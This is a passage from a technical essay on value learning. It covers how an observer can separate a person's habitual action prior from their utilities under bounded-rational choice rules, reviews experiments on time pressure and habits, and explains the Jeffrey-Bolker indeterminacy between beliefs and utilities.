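Suppose instead that the observer pays the commuter a bonus worth one unit of utility for every bus trip. The odds of choosing the bus over any other option rise by a factor of exp(α). At α = 1, the choice probabilities for the ordinary week change from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.54, 0.07), whichever of the three priors is correct. The observer can use the bonus to measure α in units of payoff, but still can't separate habit from preference.

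The bonus becomes useful when combined with a change in deliberation. If the observer pays it both in ordinary weeks and in weeks with planning, the odds of choosing the bus rise by a factor of 2.7 in ordinary weeks and 7.4 in planning weeks. The natural logarithms of these factors are about 1 and 2, so the observer learns that planning doubles α, which is the ratio needed to find the prior.

Multiplying every payoff by a known factor has the same effect in the choice rule as multiplying α by it, so this would also identify the prior. However, the observer would have to scale everything the person cares about, including things no observer can scale, such as how much a commuter enjoys fresh air. If the utility of an action is a payment m(x) plus a private liking v(x), and only the payment changes, the observer can't separate log Q(x) from αv(x).

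The method also requires α to stay the same when payoffs change. An agent with a fixed limit on deliberation would not react to doubled payoffs, and the observer would mistake all its preferences for habit. Research on rational inattention, a theory in which people acquire information to maximise utility minus the cost of the information, suggests that people fall between these two cases. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) found that people in the laboratory are more attentive when incentives rise, but not in the pattern implied by a cost linear in Shannon entropy. That cost is the average KL divergence from a person's overall choice frequencies to their choices in each state of the world. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean) found that people's mistakes respond less to incentives than the same model predicts.

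### Changing the situation

An observer can also watch the commuter in different weather. If the prior and α are the same on dry and wet days, then

log P_wet(x) − log P_dry(x) = α · (U_wet(x) − U_dry(x)) + constant.

The observer learns how rain changes the utilities. Any preference that doesn't depend on the weather cancels out along with the prior, so the observer can't distinguish a commuter who loves cycling equally in rain and sun from one who cycles out of habit.

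Similar results exist for problems with many steps. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows why one agent is not enough. An observer can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour, which leaves one free number per state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors (which set how much the agent cares about later rewards) or in two sufficiently different environments. But these results concern agents whose objective rewards randomness, which amounts to a uniform action prior. For an agent with habits, the same calculation would recover the reward plus (1/α) · log Q.

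Changing the weather and the amount of deliberation together is much more powerful than changing either alone. Suppose that the commuter in the last row of the table loses two units of utility from cycling when it rains. The odds against driving are then:

| | Bus to car | Bicycle to car |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dry, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Dry, α = 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wet, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| Wet, α = 2 | 2.5 | 0.046 |

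On dry days, planning multiplies the two odds by 5 and 15. On wet days, it multiplies them by 5 and about 2. Running either change backwards from the ordinary week gives odds of 0.1 and 0.011. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes follow straight lines that cross only at that point. The crossing point is the prior, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and the observer can find it without knowing either value of α. A constant liking for cycling can no longer be mistaken for habit, because deliberation strengthens the effect of a liking but not of a habit. The method needs at least three options, a prior that does not depend on the weather, and weather that changes the utilities enough to give the lines different directions.

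### Changing the menu

Removing an option doesn't help separate the prior from the utility. If the car is at the garage, the probabilities of the other two options keep their ratio, so the commuter takes the bus on 75% of days and cycles on 25% under all three priors.

A new menu can still show that the model is wrong. Psychologists have often found that adding a decoy, an option few people choose, shifts choices between the other options, which the rule forbids if the prior, utilities and α stay fixed. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes an experiment by Pettibone in which people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options. The decoy's effect was weaker when they had less time. If decoys worked by changing the action prior, the effect should have been strongest when people had the least time, so the decoy more likely changes how people evaluate the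 options.

### A check that the model can fail

With two levels of deliberation and one situation, the model can fit any choices that give every option some probability. With three levels, each option's change in log-probability from the first level to the third must be the same multiple of its change from the first to the second, apart from a constant shared by all options. With k levels and n options, the model imposes (k − 2)(n − 2) independent restrictions, so testing it requires at least three of each.

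For example, suppose the commuter's probabilities of driving, taking the bus and cycling are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) in ordinary weeks and (0.17, 0.42, 0.42) with planning. If even more planning led to (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), the odds of cycling over taking the bus would return to their ordinary-week value of 1 to 3, while the odds of taking the bus over driving would be higher than in ordinary weeks. No single set of utilities could explain this through changes in α.

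A failure does not show which assumption is wrong. The utilities or the prior may have changed, or the cost function for deliberation may not be a KL divergence. Gottwald and Braun plot the paths that three cost functions produce as resources grow, all with the same prior and utilities. The paths lead from the prior to the best option by different routes, and only the KL divergence keeps the log odds on a straight line.

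Passing the check gives only limited support for the claim that the observer has recovered a utility. If planning gradually replaced one habit with another, the log-probabilities could also move along a straight line, and the observer would mistake the difference between the two habits for a utility.

### Puzzles under a time limit

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the choice rule by varying both the time limit and the situation. Thirty people recruited online solved puzzles in which they set the colours of three circles to match at least one circle in each of six surrounding patches. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, only one of which was correct. After 90 training trials of 10 seconds each, they completed 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know in advance how long a trial would last, so they could not prepare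 a different habit for short trials.

The experiment used five puzzles, one of which appeared only in the test. For each person, Ortega and Stocker fitted one α for each time limit and one set of utilities for each puzzle. They set the action prior equal to the person's average frequency of each answer over all test trials, rather than estimating it from how choices changed with time. They also fixed the scale of α and the zero point of the utilities, which no choices can determine.

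The average gap between observed and fitted probabilities was 0.035 bits with the prior and 0.050 bits under the Boltzmann-rational rule, which has no prior. Both models had 37 free parameters per person for 105 independent choice frequencies, so the better fit did not come from extra free parameters, although the model with the prior did take that prior from the same data. The results favour that model's prediction that choices drift towards a person's usual answers as time runs out, over the Boltzmann-rational prediction that they drift towards picking all eight answers equally often.

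Ortega and Stocker do not show that average frequency is the right prior. Their experiment combined several puzzles with several time limits, so they could have estimated the prior from the point where the lines for different puzzles cross and compared it with the average frequencies. They also measured the fit on the same trials they used for fitting, so it does not show how well the model predicts new choices.

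The fitted α rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time limit. An observer therefore cannot assume that doubling the time limit doubles α, and needs another way to find the ratio between the two α values.

For the four practised puzzles, the correct answer had the highest fitted utility. For the unpractised puzzle, the utilities were fairly flat and varied between people. Participants presumably wanted to solve that puzzle as much as the others but had not learned the answer, so the fitted "utility" reflects what they knew as well as what they wanted. Part of the flatness also comes from the analysis. Ortega and Stocker added one to the count of every combination of puzzle, time limit and answer, which mixes 120 imaginary choices with 285 real ones. For the unpractised puzzle, this added 24 imaginary choices, spread evenly over its answers, to only 15 real ones per person.

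### Four experiments on the cost of choosing

In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) asked how the cost of deliberation grows as people deliberate more. Participants saw a picture and pressed a key, and each picture had its own best key. The researchers measured how much a person's choices depended on the picture using policy complexity, the average KL divergence from the person's overall key frequencies to their choices for each picture. Someone who always presses the same key has a policy complexity of zero.

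The experiments varied the pause between trials (0, 0.5 or 2 seconds), the number of pictures (2, 4 or 6, and then 2, 6 or 7) and the reward for a correct answer (up to 0.025 or 2.5 US cents). Complexity rose with longer pauses, more pictures and higher rewards. It was still lower than it would have been if people had only weighed rewards against time, which suggests that they also avoided mental effort. Liu and colleagues compared a model with no mental cost, one with a cost proportional to complexity and one with an added quadratic term. The table gives each model's score for predicting observations left out of the fit, where higher is better within a row:

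| Varied | People | No cost | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pause between trials | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| Number of pictures, up to 6 | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| Number of pictures, up to 7 | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Size of reward | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The quadratic cost did best every time, though most of the improvement came from including any cost. In the model used so far, the cost is linear and α is constant. With a quadratic cost, each further bit of deliberation adds more cost than the last, so α falls as a person deliberates more. Doubling every payoff then less than doubles the product αU. An observer who assumed it doubled would use too large a ratio r and attribute too much behaviour to habit, as in the example where r was 3 instead of 2.

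Liu and colleagues preregistered the behavioural tests but chose the cost models afterwards. They assumed that people earn as much reward as their level of complexity allows, which was nearly true in all four experiments. Under this assumption, the action prior equals the average choice frequencies in each condition, so comparing the cost models does not test whether a prior stays fixed when conditions change.

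The experiment on rewards needed a further assumption, the most important one for value learning. In the low-reward condition, the best and worst results differed by less than a cent, so a person who cared only about money should have made no effort, but participants did. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that a correct answer was worth 75% as much to participants in the low-reward condition as in the high-reward one, a choice they describe as ad hoc. They knew how much they paid participants, but not how much participants valued being right. An observer who offers a commuter a bonus for taking the bus has the same problem.

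### When time pressure changes more than α

Time limits are the easiest way to vary deliberation, but the ranking they give is reliable only if they don't change the utilities or the prior. Being rushed can change what a person wants. A commuter who is already late when deciding has more reason to choose the fastest option than one who decides the evening before, regardless of how much either deliberates.

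Time pressure can also change which features of an option people consider. In *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun, 2022), 16 people sorted panels of symbols into two classes within 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Their accuracy was 52%, 62% and 64%, and the best possible was 80%. With more time, people used two informative features, but with one second they relied almost entirely on one. A model with a single α could not reproduce this change because it weakens the influence of all features together. Giving each feature its own information limit let the model reproduce the change and predict choices better. A rushed commuter might similarly compare travel times and ignore cost and exercise, and an observer who used only one α would misread this as evidence about how much the commuter values each feature.

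Studies of risky choice leave the same doubt. Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, had people choose between a safe and a risky lottery, with the pairs designed so that some participants would mostly choose the safe one and others the risky one. Time pressure pushed people towards the safe lottery whichever they usually chose. This could reflect a prior that favours safety or a stronger dislike of risk under pressure, and the choices alone are not enough to determine which. Participants also drifted towards their own most frequent choice as the session went on, so an experimenter who always ran the hurried condition first would confuse that drift with the effect of deliberation.

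Time pressure can also change the prior, which can reverse the inferred ranking of the options. Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, asked 102 people to choose repeatedly between keeping more money and giving more to another participant. They had to answer within 2 seconds, had to wait at least 10 seconds, or could take as long as they liked. Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. With a fixed prior, the formula for two levels of deliberation would imply that generous people prefer the selfish option, because they choose it more often when they have more time.

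Chen and Krajbich explain the result differently. In their model, a person accumulates noisy evidence from a starting point until it reaches one of two thresholds, and time pressure brings the thresholds closer together. In one simulation, the starting point is 0.25 from the middle. A person with no preference chooses the option with the nearer threshold 62.5% of the time if the thresholds are 2 apart, and 75% of the time if they are 1 apart. The starting bias therefore acts as an action prior that has more effect under time pressure, so a generous person can become more generous when rushed and still prefer to be generous on reflection. Chen and Krajbich estimated starting points using only choices and response times from trials with no time limit, and these estimates predicted how people reacted to time pressure. If the model is right, response times can help an observer find a prior without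 rushing anyone.

Fast choices don't measure habit alone either. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trained two groups of just under 30 people for six days to give fixed responses to four pictures. One group then had to switch responses for two of the pictures. The old responses were most common when people had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, and fell by 28 percentage points when they had more than 1.1 seconds. The choice rule predicts this pattern if the old response is part of the prior.

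The other group learned that one of the rewards had lost its value and that they should stop responding to the pictures linked to it. Their unwanted responses did not fall with more time and even rose slightly. People with very little time often did nothing, including on 21.5% of the trials where responding was still rewarded. Once Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, habits weakened with time, but much less than in the first group. Schach and colleagues feared that people with almost no time to deliberate would do nothing. This inaction makes a habit of acting look weaker than it is.

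Finally, people may control how much they rely on a habit. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people practised a hidden sequence of key presses over two days, with 600 milliseconds for each response. On some trials they could choose between two keys, one of which was rewarded more often. The paper's model of these choices adds a term for how often the person had repeated an action to a term for its learned value, much as the choice rule adds log Q and αU. People used the practised action when it matched the more frequently rewarded key and suppressed it when the two conflicted. The prior then depends on the situation, and lines for different situations need not cross at a common point.

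An observer can reduce these problems by mixing short and long time limits unpredictably, as Ortega and Stocker did. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) models the action prior as changing slowly across many decisions while deliberation adapts to each one. If people work this way, the prior has little time to change between trials. The observer could ask the commuter about each trip the evening before, so that being late does not affect the choice, and allow a few seconds to answer on some evenings and several minutes on others.

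## Deciding what the prior stands for

Suppose the observer has found that the commuter's action prior is 0.90 for the car, 0.09 for the bus and 0.01 for the bicycle. The bicycle has the highest utility, but the observer still has to decide what the 0.90 represents. If it is noise, the observer can discard it and keep the utilities. But it could also reflect knowledge, if the commuter has learned that the car is usually the sensible choice and no longer bothers to check. Or it could reflect what the commuter used to value, when there were children to drop off at school.

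An observer who discards the prior may lose evidence about people's values. Several theories predict that people who repeatedly face the same kind of decision develop a prior that depends on what they want.

### The prior that costs least

So far the model has taken the prior as given. Now suppose the commuter meets situation w with probability p(w), deliberates afresh each time, and always starts from the same prior Q. Write P(x|w) for the probability of action x in situation w, and P̄(x) for the average of P(x|w) over all situations, which is how often the commuter takes action x overall. The average cost of deliberation then splits into two parts:

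Σ p(w) · KL(P(·|w)‖Q) = Σ p(w) · KL(P(·|w)‖P̄) + KL(P̄‖Q).

Only the last term depends on Q. It is zero when Q equals P̄ and positive otherwise, so the total is smallest when the prior is the person's average choice frequency. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, call this the optimal prior. With this prior, the total equals the policy complexity that Liu and colleagues measured, known more generally as the mutual information between situations and actions. It measures how much an onlooker could learn about the situation from seeing the action.

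A new prior also changes the choices, and with them the average. At the optimum the two have to agree:

P(x|w) = Q(x) · exp(αU(w, x)) / Z(w), with Q(x) = Σ p(w) · P(x|w).

Genewein and colleagues solve these equations by computing the choices from the current prior, replacing the prior with the average of those choices, and repeating both steps.

Economists and psychologists derived the same equations from different assumptions about what limits a person's choices. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models a person who does not know the options' payoffs but can learn about them, giving up 1/α of utility per unit of information in the notation used here. The optimal prior then depends on 1/α and on what the person already believed about the payoffs. A commuter who skips the traffic report fits this model. *Human decision making balances reward maximization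 and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) models a person who can see the situation but has a limited capacity to let it guide the action. This person compresses their policy, the rule that assigns action probabilities to situations, by treating different situations more alike. For example, a commuter might hear the traffic report and drive anyway.

Both theories assume that mutual information is the right measure of the cost. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention*, try to derive this measure instead. Their agent reports a probability forecast, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under their conditions, no other score both rewards honest forecasts and depends only on that probability. The average gain in score from updating the forecast equals the mutual information.

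This would be a good reason to read the prior as knowledge, since it makes the whole decision a matter of prediction, if the derivation did not treat information as a benefit. Polson and Zantedeschi's introduction adds mutual information to the agent's objective and then equates the result with the usual objective, which subtracts it. An agent rewarded for better forecasts wants more information, so penalizing information needs another justification, such as the capacity limit in their formal model. Their argument supports the logarithmic measure but does not change the choice rule.

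### Clear mornings and jammed mornings

Suppose the road is clear on 60% of mornings and jammed on 40%. The car is the right choice when the road is clear and the train when it is jammed. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Let exp(α) = 3, so that α is about 1.10, and write q for the prior probability of driving. The choice rule gives a probability of driving of 3q/(1 + 2q) on clear mornings and q/(3 − 2q) on jammed ones. The optimal prior has to satisfy

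0.6 · 3q/(1 + 2q) + 0.4 · q/(3 − 2q) = q.

The best solution is q = 0.7, since the only others, 0 and 1, would leave this commuter worse off. The commuter drives on 87.5% of clear mornings and 43.75% of jammed ones, and makes the right choice 75% of the time. A commuter with a uniform prior would be right just as often, but would have an average deliberation cost of 0.131 instead of 0.111.

The scaled gap α · (difference in utility) is log 3, or 1.10, on both clear and jammed mornings. An observer who assumes a uniform prior and α = 1 will take the log odds of the right choice as the utility gap, which gives log 7, or 1.95, on clear mornings and log(0.5625/0.4375), or 0.25, on jammed ones. The commuter would appear to care almost eight times as much about driving on a clear road as about avoiding a jam. The estimates differ because the habit of driving adds 0.85 to the clear-morning estimate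 and subtracts 0.85 from the jammed-morning one.

If the observer knows that the commuter's prior is optimal, they can calculate it from the record, because it equals the overall share of mornings on which the commuter drives. Subtracting log(0.7/0.3) from the log odds of driving then recovers the right gap in both situations, without any change in how long the commuter deliberates. Ortega and Stocker used this shortcut when they set each person's prior to that person's average answers.

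The optimal prior changes with the traffic, with what the commuter wants and with how much they can deliberate:

| Conditions | Optimal prior for driving | Drives when clear | Drives when jammed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As described | 0.70 | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| Jams on 60% of mornings | 0.30 | 56.3% | 12.5% |
| Train worth 2 on jammed mornings | 0.475 | 73.1% | 9.1% |
| α twice as large | 0.625 | 93.8% | 15.6% |
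| Jams on 25% of mornings or fewer | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the value of taking the train on a jammed morning doubles, the prior for driving falls from 0.70 to 0.475. It would fall just as far if the commuter's values stayed the same but jams rose from 40% to about 51% of mornings. An observer therefore needs a record of the traffic before attributing a change in habit to a change in values.

The last row is the most awkward case for value learning. When jams are rare enough, the best policy is to drive every day without checking. The commuter still prefers the train on jammed mornings as much as before, but their behaviour no longer reveals that preference.

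The row with the larger α shows how experiments that compare ordinary weeks with weeks of careful planning can mislead. If the planning lasts long enough for the commuter's habit to adapt, the log odds of the right choice rise by 0.76 on clear mornings and 1.44 on jammed ones, whereas with a fixed prior both would rise by 1.10. An observer who assumed a fixed prior would wrongly conclude that the commuter cares more about avoiding jams than about driving on a clear road.

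A prior also goes out of date. If jams spread from 40% to 60% of mornings and the commuter keeps the old prior of 0.7, they choose correctly on 69% of mornings, compared with 75% under an updated prior. Until the habit changes, it is evidence about how the road used to be. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* makes a similar point about perception. People tend to repeat their previous judgement, which probably helps in everyday surroundings that change slowly, but hurts in laboratory tasks where each trial is unrelated to the last.

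### How much the prior reveals about values

Matějka and McKay prove that habit responds to value in the expected direction. If an option's payoff improves in some of the situations the person considers possible, and nothing else changes, the option's optimal prior never falls, and it rises if it was strictly between 0 and 1.

Comparing the priors of different options is less reliable. In another example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is worth 1/2 for certain. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0, so all three options are worth the same on average. If one bus is always fast when the other is slow, the traveller takes each bus half the time and never takes the train, because effort is better spent on finding the fast bus. If the two buses always run at the same speed, the traveller treats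 them as a single option, taking a bus half the time and the train the other half. The prior thus reflects how useful an option is alongside the others, and an option with a prior of zero can be worth as much on average as the option with the highest prior.

The case of identical buses is also relevant to the objection about repainted buses, which Ortega and Braun answered by letting the prior change with the options. Matějka and McKay derive that change from the cost of information.

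Adding an option can make someone choose an existing option more often. Suppose a person always takes a safe option over one that pays off only in an unlikely state. A third option then appears, with a large gain in one state and an equally large loss in the other. The person now has a reason to find out which state holds, and if they learn it is the unlikely one, they may take the option they used to reject. This cannot happen in a random utility model, where people always pick their favourite but their tastes fluctuate.

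An observer with data from only one environment may not be able to tell inattention from fluctuating tastes. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that inattentive choices can match those of any additive random utility model, given fixed beliefs about the payoffs and a suitable information cost. The weights an observer fits to the choices could therefore be stable differences in taste, with no habit involved.

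The prior also depends on what the person believes about the payoffs, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that recomputes its average action probabilities from its current beliefs as it learns. In one simulation, the agent expected average payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 from three options but was unsure of each. As the penalty for using information increased, it stopped choosing the worst option, then the middle one, and settled on the option it believed to be best. A commuter with a mistaken belief about the train could settle on the car in the same way, and their habit would be evidence of the mistake as much as of their values.

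### Evidence from human choices

Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) argue in *Resource-rational decision making* that limited capacity can explain three patterns that psychologists have usually treated as errors: repeating an action regardless of its reward (perseveration), choosing differently when nothing has changed (stochastic choice), and judging an outcome by comparison with other outcomes (reference dependence).

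The choice rule predicts both perseveration and stochastic choice when α is small, because choices in every situation then stay close to the person's overall average. Lai and Gershman tested this on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. The most informative comparisons were between keys that gave equal rewards for the same picture. Equal rewards cancel in the choice rule, so any preference between such keys must come from the prior.

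In one task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When shown the other two pictures, people pressed the common picture's key more often than another key that was equally bad. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. In another task, the pictures were equally common, but one key was correct for all three. Two of the pictures also had a second correct key, and people preferred the shared key for both, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. So the prior depended on both how common a situation was and how the actions were rewarded, as the theory predicts.

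Halving the time limit from two seconds to one made people press the most common key more often for the picture where it was wrong (0.32 standard deviations) and made their choices more random (0.39). The standard reinforcement learning model that Lai and Gershman used for comparison predicted neither effect. But people had usually pressed the common key more often and earned more from it, so these results don't establish whether they were repeating an action or remembering a reward.

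Bhui and colleagues explain reference dependence by the limited number of values that a brain can tell apart. A brain with only a few internal levels does best to spread them according to how often each value occurs, so that an outcome's internal value is its rank among the outcomes the person usually meets. Suppose one commuter's trips are spread evenly between 30 and 50 minutes and another's between 30 and 70. Shortening a 40-minute trip by five minutes moves it past a quarter of the first commuter's usual trips, but only an eighth of the second's. An observer would conclude that the second commuter cares half as much about five minutes, even though the two may differ only in the trips they are used to. If this is right, the environment affects the measured utility as well as the prior.

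Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a different explanation for some of this evidence. In a typical experiment, people learn to choose between an option that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 50% of the time and, separately, between another 70% option and a 20% option. When they later choose between the two 70% options, many prefer the one they learned about alongside the 20% option. The usual explanation is that it looked better next to a poor alternative. Wagner and colleagues propose that people also chose it more often during learning and tend to repeat past choices.

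Across nine new datasets from 351 people and six older ones from 350, a model that combined learning from reward with a tendency to repeat past choices explained people's decisions better than every relative-value model tested. An observer who accepts this result should attribute the preference to the prior, while one who accepts the usual relative-value explanation should attribute it to the utility.

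### Stored value, repetition or imitation

A habit of driving could have formed in at least three ways. The commuter may have kept a running estimate of how well driving turns out, which psychologists call a cached value, and now consults it instead of thinking. Each drive may have made the next one more likely, however it went. Or the commuter may have copied the neighbours. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) note in *Habits without Values* that recent computational models mostly treat habits as cached values, whereas psychologists traditionally thought a stimulus could trigger a habit directly.

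A cached value is the most direct evidence of what the commuter has found rewarding. Imitation is evidence about the neighbours, so it helps the observer infer the commuter's values only if the neighbours want similar things and face similar roads.

Repetition can reveal values, as shown by the procedure that Genewein and colleagues use to find the optimal prior. Suppose a commuter on the road with 40% jams starts with even odds and, after each long run of mornings, adopts their own average choice frequency as the new prior. The prior for driving goes from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.59 and 0.61, and eventually approaches 0.70. The commuter only counts their own trips and never stores a value, but the count reflects what they wanted because each trip came partly from deliberation. If someone else decides how they travel, the count no longer reflects what they want.

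Compulsory trips can therefore help to tell the three explanations apart. Suppose an employer makes the commuter drive every day for a month, mostly through jams, and the observer measures the prior before and after. The table shows how the prior for driving should change under each explanation, including after two other events:

| Event | Cached value | Repetition | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
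| A month of compulsory driving through jams | Falls | Rises | No change |
| A faster road, with the same number of drives | Rises | No change | No change |
| The neighbours switch to the train | No change | No change | Falls |

The neighbours' reason for switching should not apply to the commuter. For example, if their employers started paying their train fares, the commuter learns nothing about the train itself from the switch.

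Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, separated cached value from repetition experimentally. They trained people over several days, independently varying how much each option paid and how often people chose it. In the final test, with 213 people, a difference of one standard deviation in payoff multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 9.6, while the same difference in past choice frequency multiplied them by only 1.25. Choosing an option more often did not make people rate it more highly afterwards.

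Nebe and colleagues also compared models for each person. The data favoured a model that learned only from reward for 159 people, and a combined model that also counted past choices for 18. The comparison was inconclusive for the other 36. These results probably understate the role of repetition, because the method misclassified about a quarter of the simulated people who did count their past choices. When the researchers added a simpler version of the combined model, the comparison across the whole group strongly supported that version.

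Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, found that people valued repeated options more highly. But their participants were free to choose during learning, so they could have repeated an option because they already liked it. Nebe and colleagues controlled how often people chose each option, so their result is better evidence about what repetition does by itself. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) also found that a mix of seeking reward and repeating past actions best explained how 70 people chose sequences of actions. None of these experiments tested imitation.

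*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues that people form habits by repeating actions that were often rewarded in a given setting, and that these habits then operate independently of current goals. On that account, the commuter's 0.90 is evidence that driving was once rewarding, and an observer needs other evidence to tell whether it still is.

When nobody lists the options, people seem to think first of a few that work well across many situations, even if those are poor or harmful in the current one. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) cites evidence for this. One simple model gives each option a starting probability proportional to its average value. The commuter on the road with 40% jams would then start with 0.6 for the car and 0.4 for the train, and with the same α would drive on 62% of mornings. An observer who took this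 average frequency to be the prior would misjudge each scaled utility gap by about 0.10, less than a tenth of its true size. Assuming a uniform prior would produce an error of 0.41.

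## Separating beliefs about the world from preferences

After the observer finds the commuter's action prior and corrects for it, they are left with the expected utility of each way to work, which still combines the commuter's desires with their beliefs about traffic. Even a perfectly rational agent, with no habits and unlimited time to think, can have preferences that fit more than one combination of beliefs and utilities, so this ambiguity does not come from human limitations.

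### Ranking news

The clearest demonstration comes from a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. The agent in this theory ranks propositions, such as "I get to work early" (Broome, 1990, *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*). *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) suggests treating this as a ranking of news, in which the agent ranks one proposition above another if they would be happier to learn it.

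If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of learning that one of them is true is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

U(A or B) = [p(A) · U(A) + p(B) · U(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)].

Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so no outcome has a value that is independent of beliefs. Broome's example is a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think they are to get a cramp, and how bad a cramp seems depends on how likely they think it is to make them drown.

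The ranking does reveal some beliefs about which events are more likely. Suppose the commuter would be equally sorry to be late because of roadworks or because of an accident, but would be glad to arrive early. If they would rather hear "roadworks or an early arrival" than "an accident or an early arrival", they must think roadworks less likely than an accident, because the less likely bad outcome makes the combined news less bad. But this test only compares propositions that the agent finds equally good.

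### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Let p(w) be the probability the agent gives to a possible world w, and U(w) its utility. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and define

p′(w) = p(w) · (cU(w) + d),

U′(w) = (aU(w) + b) / (cU(w) + d).

The numbers have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking from reversing.
- cU(w) + d > 0 for every world, which keeps the probabilities positive.
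- c · Σ p(w)U(w) + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To see why the ranking survives, multiply p′ by U′. The factor cU + d cancels, leaving p(w) · (aU(w) + b). Averaging over the worlds where a proposition A is true then gives

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d).

The new utility of A depends only on its old utility, and its derivative, (ad − bc)/(cU(A) + d)², is always positive, so the preference ranking stays the same.

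When c = 0, the probabilities don't change, and a and b only set the unit and zero point of utility. Bolker proved that, under his axioms, every other pair of beliefs and utilities that fits the ranking comes from a transformation of this form.

For example, suppose the commuter gives probability 1/2 to arriving on time, 1/4 to arriving early and 1/4 to arriving late, with utilities 0, 1 and −1. Take a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2. The three probabilities are multiplied by 1, 3/2 and 1/2, which gives p′ = (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) and U′ = (0, 2/3, −2). The two pairs rank all the possible news in the same order:

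| News | Utility under p and U | Utility under p′ and U′ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 1 | 2/3 |
| On time or early | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| On time | 0 | 0 |
| Early or late | 0 | 0 |
| On time, early or late | 0 | 0 |
| On time or late | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| Late | −1 | −2 |

Under the original pair, the commuter thinks early and late arrivals are equally likely and cares equally about both. Under the transformed pair, they think an early arrival is three times as likely as a late one, but find lateness three times as bad as earliness is good. Samet and Schmeidler prove that this trade-off is general. The beliefs that fit a ranking range from pessimistic to optimistic, and more optimistic beliefs go with utilities in which further improvements matter less. With three outcomes, multiply the odds of the best against the worst by the ratio of the utility gain from middle to best to the gain from worst to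 middle. The product is the same for every pair that fits the ranking. Here it is 1, from 1 · 1 under the original pair and 3 · 1/3 under the transformed one.

With a = d = 1 and b = 0, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the commuter's probability of being late can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The probability of arriving on time stays at 1/2, because learning that the commuter will be on time is exactly as good as learning nothing.

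The difference matters once an assistant combines the commuter's utilities with its own probabilities. Suppose the assistant knows a new route that gets the commuter to work early 60% of the time and late 40% of the time. The route's expected utility is 0.2 under U, which is better than arriving on time, but −0.4 under U′, which is not. The two utilities therefore lead to opposite advice, even though both fit the commuter's ranking.

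The ranking alone determines the beliefs in one case, when the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. Then cU + d becomes negative somewhere unless c = 0. However, Broome finds no clear account of what makes preferences unbounded in this sense. It isn't enough that every proposition has a better and a worse one. An observer would struggle to show that a commuter's preferences are unbounded.

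### Whether probability and utility are one object

Because of the transformation, Abram Demski treats probability and utility as a single object, which he calls "probutility" in *Policy Alignment* (Demski, 2018). He doubts that a person's utility function makes sense without their beliefs, so he proposes that an assistant act on the two jointly.

Probability and utility can be drawn together by representing each proposition as an arrow, with its probability p on the horizontal axis and p times its utility U on the vertical axis. The slope of the arrow is the proposition's utility. If two propositions are incompatible, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The transformation changes the axes, which changes the slopes but not their order. In the commuter's case, pU stays the same and the new probability p′ is p + pU/2.

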